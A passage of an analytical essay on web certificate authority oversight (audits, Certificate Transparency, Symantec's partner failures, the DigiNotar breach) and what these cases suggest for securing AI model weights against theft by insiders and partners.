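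The power to refuse auditors is probably the strongest of these. An audit firm that is lenient with one CA keeps one client, but if Mozilla stopped accepting its audits, the firm would be of little use to any CA that wanted Firefox to trust its certificates. The threat works only if someone notices a bad audit, which is hard to do from a two-page opinion in standard wording. The first sign is usually a certificate that should not exist, discovered after the audit has already failed.

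A root program could weaken the incentive further by assigning auditors from an approved list, with the CAs still paying them. The program would then be partly responsible for the quality of the audits, which may be why CAs still choose their own auditors.

### More detailed reports from 2027

In April 2026 Mozilla proposed requiring an extra report in which auditors describe their work in more detail. Wilson (2026) wrote in *MRSP 3.1*, a discussion of the planned changes to Mozilla's root store policy, that the usual reports often lack enough detail about a CA's controls or how the auditor checked them. Aaron Gable of Let's Encrypt's parent organisation feared that the extra report could substantially increase CAs' costs, but agreed that the industry would benefit from more transparent audits.

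Mozilla adopted the idea in *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026), which announced that CAs with roots trusted for websites must get a Detailed Controls Report for every audit period starting on or after 1 July 2027. The first full year the rule can cover therefore ends in June 2028. The auditor must describe each control, the tests they ran and how extensive those were, the evidence they used and the exceptions they found. A reader could then put the sample size into the formula above and work out what the auditor was likely to miss.

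Mozilla's *Detailed Controls Reports (DCR) Frequently Asked Questions* explains that these reports will stay confidential between the CA, its auditor and Mozilla, because they may contain details that would help an attacker. A CA may also redact the most sensitive parts of Mozilla's copy. But it probably wouldn't help an attacker to know that an auditor checked 60 key activations and found two without a second approval. Auditors could put those two numbers in the public report and keep the rest confidential.

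Mozilla doesn't plan to collect the reports routinely either. Each CA will confirm that it has one and must hand it over within 30 days if Mozilla asks, for instance during an investigation. This saves Mozilla from reading hundreds of pages about CAs it has no concerns about. But Symantec's auditors reported in one line that unauthorised employees could issue certificates, and Mozilla did nothing after receiving it. A better rule would require every CA to send in the pages on exceptions each year and make a named person at Mozilla responsible for replying.

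## Logging every certificate in public

A yearly audit is too slow for a bank worried about forged certificates, and the bank has no right to inspect every CA that browsers trust. It needs a list of all the certificates that anyone has issued in its name.

Certificate Transparency (CT) provides that list. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) describes public logs that anyone can read and whose entries can be added but not removed. ctlogs.dev's *Certificate Transparency Search*, a commercial search service, now counts 84 active logs and 30.1 billion certificates.

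### How a certificate gets into the logs

1. The CA checks the applicant as usual and signs a precertificate. This has the same contents as the planned certificate, plus a "poison" field that makes browsers reject it.
2. The CA sends the precertificate to several logs. Each log checks that the signatures lead up to a root it accepts, which keeps out spam and ties every entry to a CA.
3. Each log returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT), traditionally a promise to add the entry to its public list within 24 hours.
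4. The CA puts the SCTs into the final certificate, signs it and gives it to the website.
5. A visitor's browser checks the SCTs with the logs' public keys. Under Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy*, a certificate that lasts up to 180 days needs SCTs from two logs, and a longer-lived one needs three. At least two different operators must run those logs.
6. Monitors, which are programs that download every new entry, look for names their users care about and send alerts.

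The standard treats an improper precertificate as seriously as an improper certificate, so a CA can't dismiss one as a draft.

The fifth step gives the system its force. A thief who has a CA's key can log a forged certificate, where the bank may find it, or keep it out of the logs, in which case Chrome rejects it. (A copy of Chrome that has gone 70 days without an updated list of logs stops enforcing the rule.)

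Until recently, honest CAs could also leave certificates out of the logs, and some customers wanted them to because the logs make the names of internal systems public. Since 15 June 2026, Google has required CAs in its root program to log every website precertificate before issuing the certificate. DigiCert, a large CA that used to let customers turn logging off, now directs customers who don't want their certificates logged to private CAs, which browsers don't trust by default.

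### A tree with four entries

A log would be little use if its operator could quietly delete an embarrassing entry. Logs prevent this with a Merkle tree, a structure that combines the hashes of all the entries into one. Suppose a log holds four certificates, E1 to E4:

```
          root
         /    \
        g      h
       / \    / \
      a   b  c   d
      |   |  |   |
     E1  E2  E3  E4
```

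The log hashes each certificate to get *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*. It then computes *g* = H(*a*, *b*), *h* = H(*c*, *d*) and the root, H(*g*, *h*), where H(*x*, *y*) is the hash of *x* followed by *y*. It signs the root together with the time and the number of entries. Changing a single letter of E2 changes *b*, *g* and the root.

An inclusion proof shows that the log contains a particular entry. To check E3, the bank gets *d* and *g* from the log. It computes *c* from E3, then *h* = H(*c*, *d*), then H(*g*, *h*), and compares the result with the signed root. A match means that E3 is in the tree, because nobody can practically find different inputs with the same hash. The bank doesn't need to download the other certificates, and even in a log with a billion entries, the proof needs only about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

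A consistency proof shows that the log has only added entries. Suppose the bank saved the root when the log had three certificates. At that point *c* had no partner, so the root was H(*g*, *c*). The log now sends *g*, *c* and *d*. The bank checks that H(*g*, *c*) gives the old root and that H(*g*, H(*c*, *d*)) gives the new one. If both match, E1, E2 and E3 are still in the log, unchanged and in the same order.

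Suppose the operator deletes E2 and adds another certificate at the end to keep the total at four. The left branch of the tree becomes H(*a*, *c*) instead of *g*. To pass the consistency check, the operator would need one value for that branch that produces both the old and new roots, and it can't find one without breaking the hash function. Anyone who saved the old root can therefore catch the deletion, and the operator can't disown a root it signed.

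A dishonest operator could still keep two trees, one with the forged certificate and one without, and show the bank only the second. Each tree would pass its own checks. Laurie and colleagues expected browsers and monitors to catch this by "gossiping", or comparing the roots they had received. Hardman writes in *Where Trust Bottoms Out* that gossip never came into wide use, perhaps because a browser that asks an outsider about a certificate reveals which site its user is visiting. Chrome's two-operator rule helps, since both operators would have to hide the forgery. Google also runs its own monitor, which tests logs for missing entries and inconsistent trees (Acer, 2025, *How Chrome Monitors CT Logs*). That's reasonable protection, but it relies on Google more than the original design did.

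### What the owner of a name can find

A bank that monitors CT logs can check every logged certificate issued for its domains, whereas an auditor checks only a sample. The bank can also recognise a forgery more easily than an auditor can, because it knows which certificates it ordered. It doesn't need the CA's permission or a reason to suspect a particular CA.

This makes CT useful even when a CA's key controls are working perfectly. In autumn 2026, attackers hijacked domains under the country codes of Ghana, Sierra Leone and American Samoa and obtained certificates for them. Someone who controls a domain can usually pass a CA's checks, so an audit of the CAs might have found nothing wrong. According to Google's *Chrome's Response to Recent ccTLD Registry Hijacks* (2026), Chrome's team blocked the certificates it knew about, then searched the logs for other victims and blocked their certificates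 too. An outsider also used CT to find the improper certificates from CrossCert, a Korean partner of Symantec.

But CT records which certificates a key signed, not who used the key, because each entry contains only the certificate and the chain of CAs above it. Copying a CA's key leaves no trace in the logs until someone signs a certificate with the copy.

### Twelve certificates in plain sight

The Fina certificates for 1.1.1.1 show how long a logged certificate can go unreported when nobody checks the logs. In Cloudflare's timeline, the earliest public report was a post on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025, 561 days after the first of the twelve certificates was issued.

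Cloudflare was better prepared than most victims would be, because it operates CT logs and sells a service that includes alerts from them. But besides the gap in its alerts for numerical addresses, it owns so many names that its staff couldn't keep up with the alerts by hand, and it hadn't built good enough filters. It also hadn't turned the alerts on for all its domains because they were so noisy.

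People then tried to tell Cloudflare through its vulnerability programme on 2 and 3 September, but staff misjudged both reports. Later on 3 September, somebody posted a message to a public mailing list. Cloudflare replied within 34 minutes and had found nine of the certificates within an hour and a half.

Fina had revoked nine of the twelve certificates before any outsider complained, four of them within five minutes of becoming valid. Revocation may have been part of its tests. But if Fina's staff revoked these certificates because they had noticed the wrong address, they went on making the same mistake for more than a year. The log entries aren't enough to determine which explanation is right, because they contain the names of Fina and a fictional customer, "TEST D.D.", but not the name of the employee who typed the address or the reason for each revocation.

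Fina said the certificates appeared in the logs because of its error. Cloudflare replied that publishing test certificates was correct, and that the error was using a live key to sign certificates for an address Fina didn't control.

People other than the owner of a name should also check the certificates logged for it. Nobody had registered most of the domains that appeared alongside 1.1.1.1 in these certificates, so a simple program that checked whether the names in new certificates existed would have flagged the certificates. Microsoft's software accepted Fina's certificates, so Microsoft had a good reason to run such a program on certificates from the CAs in its root store.

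### Logs that fail, and a design without separate logs

Logs fail fairly often. In March 2025 an overloaded database caused DigiCert's Nessie 2025 log to lose entries, and Blevins (2025), in *DigiCert working to address log issues*, recommended retiring it. That July, Chrome retired another DigiCert log, Yeti 2025, after "unrecoverable errors" (Ibarra Lopez, 2025, *Retiring Digicert Yeti 2025 log in Chrome*). Websites can usually keep working because Chrome still counts SCTs that a log issued before it was retired, as long as the certificate has at least one SCT from a log in good standing.

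The original log design has become hard to run at the web's current size. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, writes that Let's Encrypt issues more certificates in a day than existed in total in 2013. Its old logs used huge databases that cost nearly a million dollars a year, and several important logs run by others had missed their deadline for adding entries. Newer "static" logs store the tree in ordinary files of 256 items, called tiles, which are much cheaper to serve. They also add each entry before returning the SCT, which removes the wait of up to a day for a forged certificate to appear.

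By November 2025, Chrome had approved static logs from three operators, and DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed no longer requiring certificates to have an SCT from an old-style log. The change has been gradual, and Valsorda (2026), in *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, found in April that large CAs such as Sectigo and GoDaddy still relied on old-style logs.

Static logs can fail too. On 30 July 2025, a new Cloudflare log called Raio permanently lost some of its tiles because of a software bug, less than a day after Cloudflare had applied for browsers to trust it. Cloudflare's monitor recorded an error within the hour but alerted nobody (Valenta, 2025, *Cloudflare Raio and Nimbus2027 log shards*). Andrew Ayer, who runs an independent monitor, spotted the gap, and Cloudflare withdrew its application the next day. Ayer could spot it because the log had to show its whole tree to everyone,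 whereas no outsider could have found a similar gap in a CA's internal records.

Browser makers are now planning to build the log into the certificate. With a Merkle Tree Certificate, a CA signs the root of a tree that may cover millions of certificates, and each website sends browsers a short inclusion proof showing that its certificate is in the tree. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) explains that a CA could not issue such a certificate without putting it in a public tree. The main motive is to send less data, since signatures that can resist quantum computers are large. Cloudflare's *Building a post-quantum certificate authority with Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) describes a new CA that will issue these certificates.

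The work has become more urgent. On 3 December, Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) announced that Chrome will stop trusting ECDSA P-256 CA keys, a common type, on 15 March 2027. Google expects CAs to offer Merkle Tree Certificates very early that year. The 2013 standard lets logs use P-256 keys too, and anyone who could forge a log's signature could attach false SCTs to a certificate that no log contains.

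Google also suggests that continuous outside monitoring could eventually replace annual audits. It probably should for checking certificates. But monitoring can't show who has a badge for the room with the HSMs, or which administrators can send data to the HSMs, so someone would still have to visit.

### Committing to a private log of access to weights

Certificate Transparency works because a forger has to show the forged certificate to a browser, and the browser can refuse it if it isn't logged. A thief who copies a model's weights doesn't have to show them to anyone, and no software checks that the copy is logged before running it. Even if the thief sells access to the model, its answers don't come with a certificate that a buyer could check against a log.

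*Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn, Blauzvern et al., 2025) applies CT's approach to models that developers release publicly. Developers sign each model and record the signature in a public log, so that people who download it can tell whether they have the genuine version. This protects users from tampered models, but it doesn't protect a developer's secret weights from being copied. For secret weights, the log could contain only the developer's own record of who accessed them.

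A developer can't publish that record in full, because it would give thieves a list of people to target. The developer can publish a hash of the record instead. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a similar scheme for training data, in which a developer publishes a commitment to a private dataset and can later prove whether a particular item was in it.

Suppose an entry reads "1 December 2026, 14:03:22, administrator 17 copied Model A to the backup site". Hashing alone would not hide this entry. If an outsider knew the usual wording and there were forty possible administrators, the 86,400 seconds in the day would leave about 3.5 million combinations, which a laptop could try in seconds. So before hashing, the developer adds a long, secret random number to each entry, which an outsider could not feasibly guess.

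The developer builds a Merkle tree from these hashes and publishes the signed root every hour, along with the number of entries. If there are four entries and an auditor asks for the third, the developer hands over the entry, its random number, and the hashes *d* and *g*. The auditor recomputes the root as the bank did, and learns nothing about the other three entries. If the developer has altered the entry since publishing the root, the check fails. The developer can't pretend the entry never existed either, because the auditor knows there were four.

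Outsiders have to save the roots, or the developer could replace them along with the log. The developer could send the roots to several organisations, or to a public log that someone else runs. If roots are published every hour, an intruder has up to an hour to edit new entries before the next root covers them.

The commitment can't show that the log was complete to begin with. A CA named Certainly discovered during its annual audit in 2026 that 5,868 certificates lacked some or all of their expected entries in its internal audit log. It had been testing its systems at around 300 certificates a second, and the logging software couldn't keep up. Google Trust Services, another CA, reports in *Missing authorization audit log entry for certificate issuance* that its own checking tool caught one missing event for a single certificate.

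If Certainly had published a root for its log on those days, every proof would have worked even though the entries were missing. Certainly could identify the gaps because it had the certificates to compare with the log. A developer whose system failed to record a copy of the weights would have nothing to compare with its log, unless separate equipment, such as the network the copy travelled over, had recorded it.

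## Extending access to partners: Symantec's registration authorities

A CA can log every use of its key and still not know who caused each one, because people outside the company may be able to trigger a signature. They often work for registration authorities (RAs), companies that check applicants for a CA. Some RAs only collect documents for the CA to review. Others can approve an application themselves, and the CA's systems then sign the certificate without anyone at the CA reviewing it.

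Symantec let four partners approve certificates themselves. Its poor supervision of them was one of the main reasons Chrome and Firefox stopped trusting its certificates.

### Four companies that could make Symantec's keys sign

Symantec explained in 2017 that it needed partners in markets where customers wanted someone who spoke their language and understood local business. It trained the partners' staff, who then did everything from checking applicants to issuing certificates. From 2014, only four partners could still do this for website certificates: CrossCert, Certisign, Certsuperior and Certisur.

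The partners never held the keys they used. The keys stayed on Symantec's systems, which signed whatever a partner's staff approved. But the certificate did not identify the partner, as Mozilla points out, and no rule required it to. A bank that found a forged certificate in its name could have worked out that a Symantec key had signed it, but not which of five companies had approved it.

In answer to Mozilla's questions, Symantec reported how many certificates active on 19 April 2017 relied on each partner's checks. The four partners accounted for 31,489. Another 340 relied on checks by six former partners, which had stopped checking applicants for website certificates between 2012 and early 2014. CAs could reuse the results of a check for 39 months, so they could issue new certificates based on a partner's checks long after the partner had lost its access. Symantec had no audits for the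 former partners.

### The certificates marked "test"

On 19 January 2017, Andrew Ayer published a list of roughly 270 suspicious certificates from several CAs, found by searching the Certificate Transparency logs for words such as "test" and "example". Symantec's keys had signed 127 of them, and according to Symantec's internal records, CrossCert had approved all 127.

Symantec (2017) sorted the certificates in its first report a week later. Ninety-three came from a CrossCert service, started the previous autumn, that let customers try a certificate before buying one. CrossCert had put "test" in place of the customer's name so that customers could tell which certificate to revoke after the trial. It had made another 12 for its own testing, and 21 dated from 2010 to 2012. The last was issued for a nonexistent domain, dev119money.com, because somebody had left out the dot after "dev".

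This was carelessness, and nobody seems to have used the certificates in an attack. But CrossCert had skipped the checks that a CA exists to perform for months, and Symantec had not noticed.

Symantec disabled CrossCert's access the same evening. The next morning, it revoked the 31 certificates that were still valid. It then discovered that CrossCert had kept incomplete records of the phone calls it was supposed to make to applicants, so Symantec could no longer show that anyone had properly checked CrossCert's 10,603 active certificates. The other partners' certificates came into doubt too, because Symantec had supervised all four companies in the same way.

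### How the controls failed

Symantec's software held back any order that contained a risky word such as "test" until somebody cleared it. CrossCert's managers told their staff to clear these orders, and the staff did. The software recorded each override, but Symantec had no process for reviewing the records.

Symantec said in its defence that it had made the filter deliberately broad, so most flags were false alarms and clearing them was part of every business day. That is a good reason to allow overrides, but it also makes reviewing them more important, because a bad override looks like all the others. Even a monthly count of each partner's overrides would probably have shown CrossCert clearing the same flag dozens of times. Symantec had other checks that nobody could override, such as one for keys that were too short.

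The rest of Symantec's supervision consisted mainly of reading the partners' WebTrust audits, and these had problems that a careful reader could have spotted. By April 2017, Symantec had also rechecked most of the partners' certificates:

| Partner | Active certificates | Problems with its audits | Errors found on review |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossCert | 10,603 | No Baseline Requirements audit until 2015–16, and that one left out some of the CAs it could issue from | 200 of 8,459 (2.4%) |
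| Certsuperior | 4,430 | Unlicensed auditor before 2016, then a damning report from a licensed one | 228 of 4,316 (5.3%) |
| Certisign | 13,521 | 2016 audit overdue | 34 of 8,685 (0.4%) |
| Certisur | 2,935 | Never had a Baseline Requirements audit | 12 of 1,550 (0.8%) |

CrossCert had narrowed its audit to save money. It gave its auditor, Ernst & Young's Korean firm, a full list of the CAs it could issue from, then cut the number the auditor would sample. The auditor did not mention the cut in its report. Symantec could have compared the CAs named in the report with those it had let CrossCert issue from, but it did so only after Ayer's discovery.

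Even a complete audit would have missed the test certificates, because the audit covered the year to June 2016 and CrossCert issued all of them before June 2012 or after June 2016. Symantec had to rely on an audit to learn about events that its own logs were recording as they happened.

Certsuperior's new auditor, Deloitte, reported in 2016 that the company had no legible CPS, that poorly trained people were issuing certificates, and that staff without trusted status could issue them too. Symantec gave Certsuperior 90 days to fix the problems, and Certsuperior then passed a follow-up audit. But Symantec only checked the certificates Certsuperior had issued in the meantime when it was closing the programme. More than one in twenty of those it reviewed had errors, the highest rate of the four partners. Most of the reasons Symantec lists are mundane, such as misspelt company names, vague locations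 and missing documents.

None of this appeared in Symantec's own audits for 2016, because exceptions in a partner's audit do not carry over to the CA's. Someone who read only Symantec's reports could learn which of its employees had improper access, but would not learn that untrusted people at a company in Mexico could use its keys. KPMG, Symantec's auditor, was supposed to check whether the partners had supplied audits and what those audits had found. Symantec admitted that both it and KPMG had "failed to note that we were missing some of the required audits" in an earlier year.

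There had also been a warning in 2014 and early 2015, when three of the four partners issued Extended Validation certificates. These required stricter checks on the applicant's identity and displayed the company's name in the browser's address bar. The partners had no audits for this work and were apparently meant to pass such requests on to Symantec. Symantec noticed, repeated the checks and found that the certificates were sound. But it seems to have relied on the partners' lack of permission to prevent more, instead of removing their technical ability to issue them, and it did not tell Mozilla.

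### UniCredit, which had its own key

Symantec also had a programme called GeoRoot, in which large customers ran intermediate CAs on their own premises. A Symantec root certified each customer's key, so browsers accepted whatever certificates the customer signed. The members were Intel, Aetna, Apple, Google and the Italian bank UniCredit.

In 2016 UniCredit's CA kept issuing certificates that broke the Baseline Requirements, and it had no proper audit. Symantec knew this, yet it told Mozilla that it had disclosed all its intermediate CAs along with their audits. (It later called the omission of UniCredit an oversight.)

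In July 2016 UniCredit produced an assessment that did not meet WebTrust standards, and Symantec told it to stop issuing certificates. Symantec let UniCredit's CA run until the end of November so that it could continue publishing its list of revoked certificates. UniCredit issued a new certificate in October anyway, and Symantec then revoked the CA.

Under the Baseline Requirements, Symantec should have revoked the CA as soon as it withdrew UniCredit's right to issue certificates, unless it took over the revocation service. When asked why it hadn't done so, Symantec replied that UniCredit operated the CA and "we did not have access to the private key". So for about three months Symantec relied on a promise from a customer it already considered unfit to run a CA.

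Mozilla shares some of the blame. Symantec's audits had mentioned missing reports from GeoRoot customers two years in a row, and Mozilla did not comment. It later acknowledged that at least one other root program had pressed Symantec harder than it had.

Dividing responsibility for audits between organisations could also leave a CA unaudited. Symantec ran two CAs for the Japanese phone company NTT DoCoMo, but left them out of its own audits because it had classed them with GeoRoot. Because Symantec operated them, no outside operator supplied an audit either. Nobody audited their infrastructure until the 2015–16 audits.

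### Was it 127 certificates or 30,000?

In March 2017, Google wrote that the number of certificates known to be affected had grown from 127 to at least 30,000 as Symantec explained the problem. It also complained that Symantec had not properly supervised at least four parties it allowed to cause certificates to be issued, and had been slow to disclose what it knew.

Symantec called these claims "exaggerated and misleading". In a statement reproduced in the blog post *Symantec deserves a certificate for shouting about Google*, it said that only 127 certificates were improper and that they had harmed no consumers. It also complained that Google had singled it out, although Ayer's list included certificates from other CAs.

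Symantec's count of bad certificates was closer to the truth. Its reviewers found errors in 474 of the first 23,010 certificates they checked, or about 2%, and most of those were probably harmless. But the 30,000 is a fair count of the certificates Symantec could not vouch for when Ayer's list came out. A browser maker has to decide whether to trust a certificate before anyone has reviewed it, so the larger number was more relevant to Google.

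Symantec refused to revoke all of those certificates, arguing that mass revocation would disrupt its customers and that it should reserve revocation for clear security risks. Instead, it chose to revalidate CrossCert's certificates from scratch and review the records behind the other partners' certificates. Mozilla objected that the partners had written those records themselves, and the audits gave reason to doubt them.

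Mozilla praised Symantec for closing the whole programme quickly, though Certisur was still checking applicants in mid-April. It was less persuaded by Symantec's argument that its auditors were at fault, and wrote that the claim of oversight "rings fairly hollow" because many of the audits were the wrong type or covered too little. Mozilla considered it luck that the other partners had not repeated CrossCert's mistakes.

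### Two years to remove a CA

Google could not block Symantec immediately, because Symantec had issued more than 30% of the certificates valid in early 2015. Google first proposed gradually reducing the maximum lifetime of the Symantec certificates that Chrome would accept. After four months of public argument, Google settled on the fixed dates in its *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017). From 1 December 2017, another company would have to issue Symantec's new certificates on separate systems. Around 17 April 2018, Chrome would reject certificates that Symantec had issued before 1 June 2016, and around 23 October 2018 it would reject all the others from the old systems. Mozilla planned similar steps for Firefox in May and October.

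The 1 June 2016 date came from the earlier scandal over Symantec's own test certificates. Symantec had already admitted to issuing 23 of them when Sleevi (2015), in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security*, reported that Google had found several more after searching the public logs for a few minutes. Google then required Symantec to log all its certificates from June 2016. Markham (2017), who led Mozilla's side of the case, explains in the message *Final Decision by Google on Symantec* that the newer certificates were less worrying because outsiders could see them. Logging therefore gave customers with newer certificates about six more months to replace them.

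Chrome also exempted a few independently audited intermediate CAs operated by other companies. By then, the only remaining GeoRoot members were Apple and Google. There was a sound reason for the exemption, though it looks self-serving. Each of these CAs had its own key, so a browser could tell its certificates apart from the rest. Certisign's certificates had the lowest error rate of the four partners, but browsers could not have made a similar exception for them because nothing in them identified Certisign.

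Symantec decided to sell the business instead of rebuilding it. On 2 August 2017, Symantec (2017) announced that DigiCert would pay it about $950 million in cash and give it a stake of about 30% in DigiCert. The sale closed on 31 October. Symantec had acquired most of the business in 2010, when it bought Verisign's security division for $1.28 billion, according to Fortune (2017). Because Symantec was paid partly with a stake, it is hard to say how much money it lost, if any. After the sale, it was no longer a certificate authority for the web.

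### Hosts, evaluators and governments

AI developers also have partners. Cloud companies run the developers' models in data centres around the world. Outside evaluators and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute test the models for dangerous abilities. Each partner's arrangement with the developer determines what it could do with the weights.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI, sorts evaluators' access into three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can only send the model questions and read its answers. At the middle level, they can see some of the model's internal workings or train it further. At the highest, they have full access to the weights. More access lets evaluators test more thoroughly, but it also gives them more to steal.

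Some of these arrangements resemble CrossCert's and others are closer to UniCredit's:

| Who has access | What they can do | Could they keep a copy? | How the access ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrossCert | Have certificates signed with Symantec's keys | No | Symantec disables its accounts |
| UniCredit | Sign certificates itself | Yes, since it held its own key | Symantec revokes the CA |
| Evaluator that only asks questions | Get answers from the model | No, though it could train an imitation on the answers | The developer disables its account |
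| Evaluator or agency that receives the weights | Run the model and change it | Yes | The developer asks it to delete the weights |
| Cloud host | Run the model on its own machines | Perhaps, if its staff can get past the hardware's protections | The developer deletes the copies it knows about |

The comparison with CrossCert works well for evaluators who only query the model, because they can't take the model with them and the developer can cut off their access in minutes. The comparison is misleading for partners who receive the weights. Even the comparison with UniCredit understates the risk for them, because Symantec could make UniCredit's key useless to an attacker by revoking one certificate, at least in software that checked for revocation. Ending a partner's contract does not stop a stolen copy of the weights from working.

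Meta discovered this in 2023, when it gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model. The full weights soon appeared on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network. Ending approvals at that point would have made little difference to anyone who wanted a copy.

Hurel and colleagues rate access to a developer's computing infrastructure as the hardest kind to detect and revoke. This matters especially for cloud hosts, since they own the infrastructure.

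### Are a cloud company's staff insiders?

In November 2025, a critic publicly accused Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, of breaking its security commitments. In its Responsible Scaling Policy at the time, Anthropic promised strong protection for the weights of certain models against most attackers, including corporate espionage teams. It excluded sophisticated insiders, whom it defined as people who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights.

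The critic argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all ran Claude in ordinary data centres, and that an executive at any of them could order a team to steal the weights. A competent team with unlimited physical access to a machine could probably read the weights from its memory. The critic concluded that Anthropic had promised a level of protection it could not deliver. The critic thought a theft was unlikely, and estimated a chance of about 6% that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk in the next year.

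Anthropic's deputy head of information security replied that the company applied the same protections in the cloud as everywhere else and made no exceptions for particular hosts, but could not discuss individual partnerships. Another employee said the scenario fell outside the policy because people with authorised access at a partner counted as insiders. The critic and several other readers had assumed that "insiders" meant Anthropic's own staff. The critic estimated that the broader reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the promise, when readers would have expected 50 to 100.

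The second employee doubted that thousands of people at the partners had authorised access to the weights. They said they had read the exception as covering only people with that authorisation, and did not know why the policy referred to systems instead. On this reading, Anthropic had promised to withstand an attack by a technician who could touch the machines but had no authorisation. The employee believed Anthropic could do this, but had not followed all the details of how it vetted its partners' security.

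A third participant thought the critic was exaggerating what cloud staff could do. Amazon designs its servers so that no employee can read a customer's data, and the security firm NCC Group had examined the design and found no gaps. The critic answered that people with unlimited access to hardware have long been defeating such protections, and that Anthropic itself had published a paper on the extra measures a data centre would need.

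The critic had the better argument about wording. An experienced reader and a company employee disagreed about whether the policy covers thousands of people, so it does not make clear who can get at the weights. Under the capability test that CAs face, a host's technicians would count if they could extract the weights, whether or not they were authorised to. The exchange did not resolve whether they could, which is a technical question. NCC Group's review is useful evidence, but it covered Amazon's general design, not the particular machines running Claude at three companies.

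Anthropic has since replaced much of the policy, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Any developer that rents its computers could face the same ambiguity.

### A checklist for delegated access

Symantec's failures suggest five things to require of a developer that lets partners use or hold its weights.

1. Name every partner and state what it can do. The public got a full list of Symantec's partners only because Mozilla asked for one after the scandal. A developer should list its hosts, evaluators and government users, and say whether each can query the model, read the weights or copy them. An outsider can then ask a named partner whether the description is right. If a contract keeps a partner's name secret, the developer should still include it in the total.

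2. Make every use traceable to a partner and a person. CrossCert's certificates looked like Symantec's own, so only Symantec could tell them apart. Each partner should have its own accounts and, if it holds the weights, its own marked copy. A developer could change a few unimportant digits in each copy so that a leaked one would reveal its source, although a thief with two copies could compare them and perhaps remove the marks.

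3. Audit everything a partner is able to do. The auditor should get the list of systems from the developer, since CrossCert was able to shorten its own. The developer's auditor should also report any serious exception in a partner's audit, and confirm that no system has fallen between the two audits as NTT DoCoMo's did.

4. Have someone outside the partner review its overrides. If a host's engineer uses emergency access to a machine that holds the weights, the developer should hear about it at once and ask why. It should also publish the number of overrides each year. A partner that reports none at all may simply not be recording them.

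5. Be able to end the access without the partner's help. Hurel and colleagues recommend credentials that expire automatically, along with checks for forgotten accounts. For stored weights, the developer should keep the decryption key in its own HSM, where it can withhold the key from a host. It should rehearse this, because Symantec found out that it couldn't run UniCredit's revocation service only when it needed to. Withholding the key would do nothing about a decrypted copy that someone at the host had already taken, so the developer has to test the host's protections before it sends the weights.

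## Reconstructing misuse after a breach: DigiNotar

Symantec had good records of CrossCert's overrides but didn't read them. When an intruder takes over a CA's servers, the records can't be fully trusted, because the intruder may have edited them. DigiNotar was a Dutch CA that issued certificates for websites, for legally binding electronic signatures and for the Dutch government's online services. It had this problem after a break-in in 2011.

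DigiNotar hired Fox-IT, a Dutch security company, to find out what the intruder had signed. *Black Tulip*, Fox-IT's final report (Hoogstraaten, Prins et al., 2012), identifies 531 false certificates. Fox-IT could not establish whether there were more, although it had copied the disks of 265 machines.

### From the first entry to bankruptcy

The intruder got in through public web servers running outdated software with known flaws, then worked through the office network to the segment that held the CA servers. Those servers stood in a room behind several electronic doors and a hand scanner. But Fox-IT's interim report, *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011), found that they could be reached from the management network and that a single weak password gave control of them all.

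| Date in 2011 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 June | The intruder takes over two web servers |
| 1 July | The intruder reaches the segment with the CA servers |
| 10 July | The intruder issues the first known false certificate, in Google's name |
| 19 July | DigiNotar discovers false certificates and starts revoking them |
| 4 August | Large-scale interception of Iranian users' connections to Google begins |
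| 28 August | A Gmail user in Iran posts a browser warning on a Google forum |
| 29 August | DigiNotar revokes the Google certificate used in the attack |
| 3 September | The Dutch government withdraws its trust, and a director acting for the state takes charge |
| 20 September | A court declares DigiNotar bankrupt |

DigiNotar had an automatic test that compared issued certificates with back-office orders, but it had stopped working. When staff restored it on 19 July, it immediately found certificates that nobody had ordered. Staff revoked one batch that day and two more by 27 July, and at the end of the month they believed they had contained the break-in.

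They had missed the certificate that did the most harm because its record was missing from the CA's database. It was discovered seven weeks after the intruder made it, and only because the Gmail user happened to be using Chrome, which had an extra check for Google's own sites. DigiNotar's software couldn't find the certificate to revoke it, so staff made another one with the same serial number and revoked that.

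### Subtracting the known certificates

A CA revokes a certificate by its serial number, so Fox-IT needed the serial numbers of all the false certificates. The CA software's logs recorded the name in each new certificate but not its serial number.

The software also kept two databases on each of DigiNotar's eight CA servers. One held the certificates, and the other seemed to hold only serial numbers. The intruder had tampered with both, but deleted files often stay on a disk until something overwrites them. Hoogstraaten and colleagues therefore collected every version of the two databases they could find, including deleted ones, and compared them:

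1. Set A contained every number in the serial-number databases.
2. Set B contained the serial number of every certificate in the certificate databases.
3. They removed from A every number that was also in B.

Suppose A contains 501, 502, 503 and 504, and B contains 501, 502 and 504. The server apparently assigned 503 to a certificate that is now missing. The intruder may have deleted the certificate, or the software may have failed while creating it.

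As an extra check, the investigators compared the leftover numbers with a list of issued certificates that DigiNotar had exported. They ended up with 236 they could not explain:

| Server | Used for | Unexplained serial numbers | False certificates in the logs with no known serial number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-CA | Websites and other public services | 203 | 198 |
| Taxi-CA | A taxi-driver registration project | 24 | 0 |
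| Root-CA | DigiNotar's own roots | 7 | 0 |
| Qualified-CA | Legal signatures and government services | 2 | 0 |
| The other four | Large clients, lawyers, card payments and tests | 0 | 0 |

The last column comes from the logs, where the investigators identified 531 false certificates by their names. Many were easy to spot, such as the 25 the intruder had made for www.cia.gov and the one for "*.*.com". The databases still contained 332 of the 531, with their serial numbers, and the Gmail user's post supplied one more. Fox-IT had a name but no serial number for the other 198.

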